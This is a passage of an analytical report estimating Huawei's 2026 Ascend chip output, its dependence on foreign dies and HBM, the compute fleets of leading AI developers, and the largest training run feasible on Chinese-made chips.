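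Half of the chips in this estimate are 950PRs, and the figure used for them, 750,000, is Huawei's reported target rather than a count of deliveries. Tom's Hardware reported, before most of the deliveries were due, that Huawei had sent samples to customers in January and planned full-scale shipments for the second half of the year. Broker research cited in 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese financial news item of 30 November, described the 950PR as in volume production but still gave about 750,000 as a target. A shortfall of 200,000 chips would lower the estimate by about 100,000 H100e.

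According to the same research, the 950DT would reach customers in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, mainly because production capacity was limited. That could move many of Epoch AI's 320,000 950DTs into next year's total. In September, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 60% because it couldn't get enough components.

Huawei's revenue offers a rough check on Epoch AI's chip counts. The company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, after $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing by the chip counts gives an average of about $8,000 per chip in 2026 and $9,400 in 2025. The 2026 average may be lower because the 950PR probably costs less than chips with HBM, and the two are close enough to suggest that the counts aren't wildly wrong. The 2026 average is harder to reconcile with the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT.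 If Huawei sold 320,000 of those at that price, only $5.6 billion would remain for the other 1.18 million chips, or less than $5,000 each. Huawei may not sell that many 950DTs in 2026, or it may keep some for its own cloud business.

### Why other estimates are lower

IFP used collected forecasts to estimate that Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. It counts a B300 as about 3.8 H100e, so the range is roughly 235,000 to 610,000 H100e. IFP puts this at 1–2% of American production, which it defines as all chips designed by US firms, including Google and Amazon. The whole range is below Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e.

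Much of the difference between IFP's and Epoch AI's estimates is due to the 950PR, which uses slower memory. IFP's low figure comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and couldn't make even a million Ascend chips in 2026. They expected enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C. They dismissed slower memory, which Huawei could use instead, as unsuitable for large-scale inference and for training leading models with modern methods. Epoch AI counts chips with slower memory at full value because the H100e measure ignores bandwidth. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate would be about 500,000 H100e, well inside IFP's range.

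Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis roughly agree on how many chips Huawei can equip with Chinese HBM. They disagree about foreign HBM, which Epoch AI expects to be enough for another 510,000 chips in 2026, and about whether to count chips with slower memory. Epoch AI counts them, as would a buyer who mainly processes long prompts, but a buyer who wants to train a frontier model would have more reason to exclude them, as SemiAnalysis does.

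IFP's high figure comes from Bloomberg and has a different weakness. According to an article carried by IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' association, the projections behind the figure included dies already in Huawei's inventory and the company's internal yield estimates. Huawei can turn those dies into accelerators only if it can find memory for them, and some of them came from Taiwan.

### Taking out the foreign parts

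TSMC may have made most of the logic in Huawei's chips until recently. In 2024 Huawei got around the export controls by buying about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies from this source.

They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, an older model with one die, and 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, which have two. Together, the two years' chips needed a little over 2 million dies. Even if Huawei lost a fifth of the TSMC dies in packaging, the rest would have been enough for every Ascend it shipped in those two years.

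Huawei may also have used dies from SMIC, which was making Ascend dies at the time. We therefore can't judge from the 2024 and 2025 shipments how well SMIC's lines worked. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC logic and Korean memory. It thought China might not yet have made these chips in volume by itself. The 950 series is better evidence of SMIC's production, because SMIC makes its dies on N+3, but the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate could still contain some of the stockpiled TSMC dies.

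The foreign memory is easier to trace. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in December 2024, between the announcement of the HBM controls and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the stockpile to about 13 million stacks.

Epoch AI estimates what was left of it in 2026:

1. Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks of 16 GB each.
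2. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. With a fifth lost in packaging, these used up 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks, with the same losses, are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI attributes the other 150,000 910Cs to smuggled HBM, a part of its estimate that it calls highly speculative. It treated unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors as sales of restricted memory, then converted the excess revenue to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each. According to Wang and colleagues, intermediaries can ship partly assembled modules to China, where companies remove the HBM and repackage it with Chinese logic dies.

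Excluding every chip with foreign memory, Huawei's 2026 output falls from 880,000 H100e to about 500,000, or roughly 2% of Nvidia's. Three-quarters of that is the 950PR, whose memory could come from CXMT but has no confirmed source. The 950DTs with Chinese HBM provide only 120,000 H100e, about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. This figure is the most relevant for training and other work that needs fast memory. DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 950DTs would use up two-thirds of that supply.

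### Cambricon, Alibaba and the others

Chinese companies besides Huawei also design AI chips, including Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance, and Alibaba, through its T-Head unit. Estimates of total Chinese production usually treat these other firms as a group. Bernstein, an investment research firm cited by IFP, put the combined output of Huawei's Chinese competitors at half of Huawei's in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic computing power, which would make the others' output about a quarter of Huawei's.

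If these ratios held in 2026, the other designers would add between 220,000 and 440,000 H100e, for a Chinese total of 1.1 to 1.3 million. The higher end looks difficult to reach with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which leaves the other designers a quarter of CXMT's. That would be enough for only about 70,000 chips with as much memory as a 950DT. The other designers must therefore rely on foreign HBM, slower memory or a larger share of CXMT's output, which would leave less for Huawei.

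Cambricon also needs wafers. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have more capacity for its chips as Huawei's own factories started production, but those factories will need DUV machines too.

### The outlook to 2030

For later years, Epoch AI calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It starts from SemiAnalysis's forecast of CXMT's HBM wafers, applies yields, adds a tenth for XMC, and assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. It then divides the memory among the chips on Huawei's roadmap. In this estimate, Huawei's output rises to just under 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million. Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's or less throughout the period.

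The 2026 result is sensitive to assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's wafer figures as the rate at the end of each year, not the average for the year, and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. These two assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Without them, Huawei could make about 480,000 H100e with Chinese HBM. The difference is large for a Chinese developer, but even the higher figure is only 2% of Nvidia's output.

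Memory supply explains less of the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's total computing power in 2028 than in 2026. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but the ratio of computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where Huawei reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Even if smuggling added ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power.

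For an optimistic 2030 scenario, Epoch AI also assumed that Chinese companies could process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and would use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch AI doesn't treat this as a forecast because the calculation depends on the speed and memory of a chip for which Huawei hasn't published specifications.

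Using that much memory would also require a lot of logic. At 12.6 H100e per wafer, as in the example above, 12 to 18 million H100e would take 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, at least as much as all the advanced capacity Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027. Better yields and denser circuits would reduce the number of wafers needed, and SMIC's reported goal of half a million wafers a month by 2030 would be far more than enough. But if SMIC's expansion falls far short of that goal, logic could replace memory as the limit on Huawei's output, and the lack of EUV would constrain China much more directly than it does in 2026.

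## Estimating how much computing power frontier developers use

Comparing Huawei's output with the computing power of one leading American developer is fairer than comparing it with Nvidia's much larger output, because no single developer uses everything Nvidia makes. Little new evidence on the size of individual training runs has appeared since 2025, but evidence on spending has improved because Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish accounts to sell shares.

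### The final training run

A model's final training run is the one that produced the released version, including its post-training. Outsiders estimate its size from the hardware or from the model:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. For each parameter and token, the chips do about two operations to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameter, which is where the 6 comes from. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters used for each token.

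Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It used 16,000 H100s, which would need about 70 days to do that much arithmetic at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. That is a plausible length for a training run. Most leading developers publish neither set of inputs, so outsiders have to guess several of them, and the errors multiply.

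OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI found above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4, and a year later Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. No reliable public estimate exists for the leading closed models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

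The best substitute is to extrapolate from the growth trend. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. If the largest training runs kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, they reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026.

A developer training for 90 days at 40% utilisation would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents for a run of Grok 4's size and 400,000 for a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both figures assume 8-bit arithmetic throughout and would double with 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower but less likely to cause numerical errors.

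### Why GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5

The largest runs haven't always produced the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

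Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to improve a model greatly by rewarding its good attempts at problems. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

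OpenAI scaled up post-training on a model smaller than GPT-4.5. It could in principle have applied the new methods to a model that large, but that would have taken more experiments and more high-quality training problems, and competitors were pressing it to release something soon. The final training run was therefore smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development (R&D) was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

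Epoch AI expected later runs to grow again. By one estimate, developers could increase the computing power used for post-training tenfold every four months, which would soon make it as large as pre-training. After that, tripling post-training would greatly increase the total computing power needed. This is consistent with the SemiAnalysis estimates that Qian cites, in which post-training takes more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power by late 2026.

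It has also become harder to say where a training run begins and ends. For example, a developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and nobody has settled whether the smaller model's total should include the computing power used for the larger one.

### Reinforcement learning and idle arithmetic

The post-training that has grown quickly is mostly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts at problems. Generating these attempts is inference, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

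Suppose the developer trains on every attempt. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. But if generation runs at 5% utilisation and training at 35%, generation takes about 70% of the chip time. These utilisation figures are only illustrative, but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also assumes a large difference, with 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Its appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%.

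When utilisation is low, a run's FLOP total is a poor guide to the number of chips it needs. If half of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the developer would need about 200,000 H100e instead of 80,000 for 90 days. It would also want chips with fast memory, the kind Huawei finds hardest to make.

### What developers spend on research

Most R&D computing power goes into work other than final runs, including experiments, synthetic data and models that the developers never release. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from their FLOP, the chips' speed, utilisation and rental prices, and compared it with each company's total R&D bill for computing power:

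| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. The final runs probably account for a higher share of the arithmetic, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Jobs fail, researchers stop to fix errors, and machines sit idle between tests.

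Experiments also reduce the risk of wasting the final run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who considers them essential before a long and costly pre-training run. Grok 4 may be an example of what happens without enough experiments. Its pre-training used more data than any other model's at the time, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had found.

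A developer that follows the leaders might be able to skip many experiments, since it can learn from their papers, their models' outputs or just the knowledge that something works. It would then spend a larger share of its R&D budget on final training runs. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video model. Without Hailuo's training runs, it falls to about 12%, though that is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes other Hailuo work. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and it would be unwise to assume that Chinese developers can keep pace with only a small research budget.

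### Research against service

OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference in 2024, which left roughly 70% of its computing budget for R&D. In 2025 OpenAI split the budget about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

By contrast, Anthropic has shifted its computing spending toward R&D. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so R&D took about 60%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill, and serving customers took at most 27%. Free access to its Claude models accounts for most of the rest.

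Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so the low share of its computing power that goes to customers doesn't mean that demand is low. With more chips, it would presumably have served more customers.

Research and service also overlap more than these percentages suggest. Anthropic's research share includes its own staff's use of Claude, which is inference. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A developer that wants to keep pace may soon need a large inference capacity for its own research, even before it serves customers.

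### The fleets of the five largest developers

Epoch AI's fleet estimates cover all the chips that each developer uses for research, training and inference, whether it owns or rents them:

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
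| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate is the strongest of these. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1.45 kW, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2.1 kW per chip but counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a megawatt supports about 1,200 H100e. Assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's mix of sales, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million H100e from power. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 and got 1.64 million.

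Anthropic's figure comes from a less neutral source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 GW. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but its cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips could explain part of the gap, as could capacity that arrived late in the year. There is also physical evidence for a large fleet, as Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e. Anthropic's total of roughly 1.2 million H100e is therefore plausible, but less certain than OpenAI's.

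It is hard to tell how many of Google's and Meta's AI chips go to frontier development, because both companies also use them for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many to other firms. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses between one-third and two-thirds of Google's operating fleet, but says this involves a lot of guesswork.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines an H100e by 8-bit speed only, and all five totals use that definition. The fleets would therefore look somewhat too small next to figures for Nvidia's output that count 4-bit speed. The value of Huawei's Ascend 950 is the same by either method.

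A developer doesn't need the largest fleet to compete. Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, roughly half of OpenAI's total, and was among the leading developers in 2025. Meta had about a million at the end of 2025 and was still trying to catch up. The five fleets show what the best-supplied developers use, which may be more than a very good developer needs.

### How fast the target is moving

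OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, which it estimates would be roughly another fourfold increase. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e and Anthropic almost 5 million. Anthropic's computing bill rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which is consistent with roughly fourfold growth.

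Some of the new capacity is in very large single sites. The largest in the world, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, has about 1.2 million H100e, as many as Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. That figure follows from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts this at 7% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected no other site to be much larger until the second half of 2027, according to a post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

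If one developer used all of Colossus 2 for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could train a model with about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 15 times the compute used to train Grok 4. This is an upper limit and doesn't imply that anyone has trained such a model. SpaceXAI has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of the older Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so adding up the two companies' fleets for 2026 would count some chips twice.

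The leading developers' computing power can't quadruple every year for very long. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing only about 2.5-fold a year, so these developers have to take a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that two developers with a 20% share would reach about 80% within five years if their computing power quadrupled annually while the world total tripled. Their growth would probably have to slow before then, and a Chinese developer trying to keep pace would have slower growth to match.

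### The need under each standard

The lower estimate for one frontier model comes from Grok 4, and the higher one comes from the fivefold trend. OpenAI's R&D computing capacity suggests that the higher estimate is realistic. If OpenAI used a tenth of its roughly 900,000 H100e of R&D capacity for final runs, it could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and its fleet has grown since. But that total would have to cover every model it released, and reinforcement learning would lower it.

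The best guide to how much computing power a developer needs to keep pace is the part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's fleets used for R&D, assuming each company divides its fleet between R&D and other uses in the same proportions as its spending. A follower that can copy successful methods may need less, though the evidence from MiniMax and Z.ai doesn't show how much less.

The computing power needed to serve users depends on how many there are and what they ask for. At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's fleet served around a billion people, or about 1,150 users per H100e. People who give agents long tasks use far more computing power than those who ask a chatbot a few questions. H100e is also a weak measure of a fleet's capacity to serve users. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. A fleet with slow memory could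 need many more H100e to provide the same service.

The table shows how much computing power one developer needs. The fleet figures are for the end of each year. Those for 2026 assume fourfold growth from 2025 and the latest known split between research and serving users.

| Standard | Basis | H100e, 2025 | H100e, 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier model | A 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and 2.5 × 10²⁷ in 2026 | 80,000 | 400,000 |
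| Keeping pace | R&D capacity of Anthropic or OpenAI | 0.7–0.9 million | 3–3.5 million |
| Serving users | Inference capacity of Anthropic or OpenAI | 0.5–0.9 million | 1.3–3.5 million |

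## Working out the largest training run possible on Chinese-made chips

Of the chips Huawei is making in 2026, the Ascend 950DT suits training best, because it pairs SMIC's logic dies with fast memory. The formula for estimating a training run from its hardware also gives the largest run that a developer could complete on it:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer has 100,000 950DTs, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, the cluster does 3 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. A training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would therefore use about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 13 times the training compute of GPT-4 and about half that of Grok 4.

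On the same assumptions, the 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly wants to install in Inner Mongolia could complete a run of about 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over four-fifths the size of Grok 4's. A run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size projected for mid-2026 from the growth trend, would take them about 20 months.

The results depend heavily on utilisation and on the number format. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips complete half as many FLOP. The table gives the size of a 100-day run in units of 10²⁶ FLOP:

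| Utilisation | 100,000 chips, 8-bit | 100,000 chips, 16-bit | 160,000 chips, 8-bit | 160,000 chips, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 3.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

Only the larger cluster running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation exceeds the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. Every entry is less than a quarter of the trend figure for 2026.

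A developer could also train for longer. Another 100 days would double the size of the run, while frontier runs, growing fivefold a year, would get about 55% larger. This would narrow the gap, but the developer would have no new model to sell for more than six months and would be stuck with the design it started with.

### One run before several

DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would be half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A second developer could match DeepSeek by taking the other half, but that would leave none for anyone else, including firms that want them for inference. If ten developers shared the supply equally, each would have 32,000 chips and could do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 100 days, less than Grok 3 required. China could therefore do one training run close to Grok 4's size well before it could do several.

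ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that even one training run at the largest possible scale would require Chinese companies to concentrate their chips more than any American lab does, which is difficult while they compete so hard with one another.

The theoretical limit is higher. All 320,000 950DTs in one cluster could complete 8.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. Adding the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei hopes to make, which have the same logic dies, would bring the total to 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That total, from a whole year's output of Huawei's newest chips, would roughly match the trend figure for a single frontier run. Nobody could do this in practice, because Huawei delivers the chips over many months to many customers, and the 950PR's slow memory makes it poorly suited to much of the work.

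Chips from other Chinese designers add less to the largest possible training run than their sales suggest. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025. But chips from different designers use different software, communication systems and number formats, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one model on several designers' chips together. The other designers' chips can still run experiments and serve users, which frees Ascend chips for the main run.

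Huawei's next chip should help. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Wang Tao, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that the company would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, months earlier than planned. Each new generation is supposed to have about twice the computing power of the last. If the 960DT does, 100,000 of them could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, though Huawei would still have to obtain enough fast memory to build them.

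### Is 30% utilisation realistic?

The best support for 30% comes from Huawei. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), the company reports training a large mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% utilisation. Its engineers had first simulated many versions of the model to find one that suited the hardware, and had reworked how the chips exchange data and use memory. Given this tuning, and because the run used a sixteenth as many chips as the first calculation above, 30% looks like a better than typical result for Huawei's chips.

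The number format makes it look even more optimistic. The Ascend 910C and earlier models have no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Huawei's 30% must be a share of the 16-bit peak. Switching to 8 bits doubles the peak, but the real speed rises by less because parts of the work stay in 16-bit or wait for data. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a good example of 8-bit training on Nvidia H100s. The run reached about 585 trillion operations a second per chip, which is about 60% of the H100's 16-bit peak but only 30% of its 8-bit peak. On much longer texts, the speed fell to about 204 trillion, or 10% of the 8-bit peak.

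ZGCM-1's main run used 192 chips and Nvidia's mature software. A developer with 100,000 950DTs would have to match ZGCM-1's efficiency with about 500 times as many chips and weaker software to reach the 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first calculation.

Reinforcement learning lowers average utilisation further. If it makes up half of the arithmetic and runs at 10% utilisation, while pre-training stays at 30%, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would complete about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The loss could be smaller, since much of reinforcement learning is running separate copies of the model. A developer can move that part to other chips, in other buildings if necessary, and keep the 950DTs for pre-training.

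### CANN

A developer writes a model in a general programming framework, and a lower layer of software turns it into instructions for the chips. For Huawei's chips, this layer is CANN. It controls how the chips divide the work, how they use memory and whether they can calculate while data is still arriving. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI thinks it is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

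Part of the difficulty came from the chips. Earlier Ascends applied one instruction to a whole block of data at a time, which saves silicon but is hard to program and incompatible with code written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 also supports the CUDA approach, in which a programmer writes instructions for one thread of work and the chip runs many threads at once. Huawei used some die area for this even though it was making the dies smaller, so it evidently considers software a serious obstacle.

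Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Huawei have worked together on TileLang, a programming tool that also supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, and tested it on a system of 128 Ascend 950s. Code written in TileLang should be easier to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

Epoch AI expects this kind of work to lead to more of it, because developers who use the chips most intensively find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more developers. Nvidia has benefited from the same process for years. The process has only just started in China, where developers still choose Nvidia's chips for training when they can get them.

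### Lost time

Utilisation describes how fast a cluster works while it is running, but large clusters also lose time to stoppages. During training, the chips have to combine their results at every step, so a single faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. Developers save a copy of the model at intervals, and after a failure they return to the last copy and repeat the work done since.

Failures become more frequent as the cluster grows. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a rate chosen only for illustration, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 55 failures a day, or one every 26 minutes. Failed cables, optical parts and power supplies would add to that number.

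Cunningham assumes that a large Chinese cluster makes progress during 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. This assumption cuts the run on DeepSeek's planned cluster from 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to between 1.7 and 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese developers haven't published the data needed to check the 40% to 75% range. Huawei has reported a 70% cut in daily training failures but not the starting rate, so it's unclear how many failures remain.

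Cunningham also estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does eight to ten times as much training as a 950DT, although its raw speed is about five times as high. If that is right, Huawei's chips lose a further 40–50% of their training performance relative to Nvidia's when running in a large cluster.

### Networks of thousands of chips

Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, because AI is a parallel computing problem and the country has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk quotes him but disagrees. His argument works for jobs that split into independent pieces, but in training the pieces depend on one another, so every extra chip also adds data traffic between chips.

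Some of this traffic comes from combining results at the end of each step. Mixture-of-experts models add more because their specialised parts, or experts, sit on many different chips, and the network has to carry each token to the chips that hold the right experts.

All 384 chips in a CloudMatrix can send data at 0.4 TB/s each at the same time. The 72 chips in Nvidia's Blackwell rack can each send data at 0.9 TB/s within the rack but only about 0.1 TB/s outside it, so Nvidia's customers also have to keep the heaviest traffic within a rack.

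The new Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips, too many for Huawei to give every chip full-speed access to every other. Huawei joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight of these groups through a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but chips at opposite ends of the system share links with many others, which can become congested. Huawei's advertised speed works out at about 1 TB/s per chip in each direction, but that is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it more slowly.

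How much this slows training depends on the software. A developer can place the parts of a model that communicate most on neighbouring chips and send only occasional updates across the shared links. A large SuperPoD also suits mixture-of-experts models, since with more chips, each has to hold fewer experts. Epoch AI doesn't think there is enough evidence from real workloads to conclude that the larger network makes up for the weaker chips, and Huawei hasn't published the connection speed between distant parts of a SuperPoD.

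The clusters in the calculation are much larger than even a SuperPoD. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would fill about 20 SuperPoDs, with another network connecting them. Huawei says its technology will soon support clusters of 100,000 chips.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia, is already near the size of DeepSeek's planned cluster but has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW.

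Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, so Epoch AI estimated them. It measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat the equipment could remove, and derived the site's power from that. It then inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. As a check, Epoch AI confirmed that the site's substation, which can supply 304 MW, and its backup generators, which can supply 230 MW, are both large enough for the estimate to be plausible.

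A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times says instead that Huawei has installed many of its latest chips at Horinger, which would mean 950s. Satellite images can't show which account is right, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the first building for 950s to open until early 2028. If Epoch AI is right, the chips at the site are mostly 910Cs, which contain foreign parts, so the site is poor evidence of what DUV lithography can supply.

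Since 910Cs would train in 16-bit arithmetic, the site can do about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At 30% utilisation, it could complete a run of about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days if no time were lost. That is somewhat more compute than was used to train Grok-3. However, the chips are spread across three buildings in two zones, and it isn't known whether Huawei has ever used them all for one job.

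The largest Chinese sites are also behind the world's largest. Epoch AI finds that the world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024. Horinger reached that size two years later, in August 2026, while the world record was doubling every seven months. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

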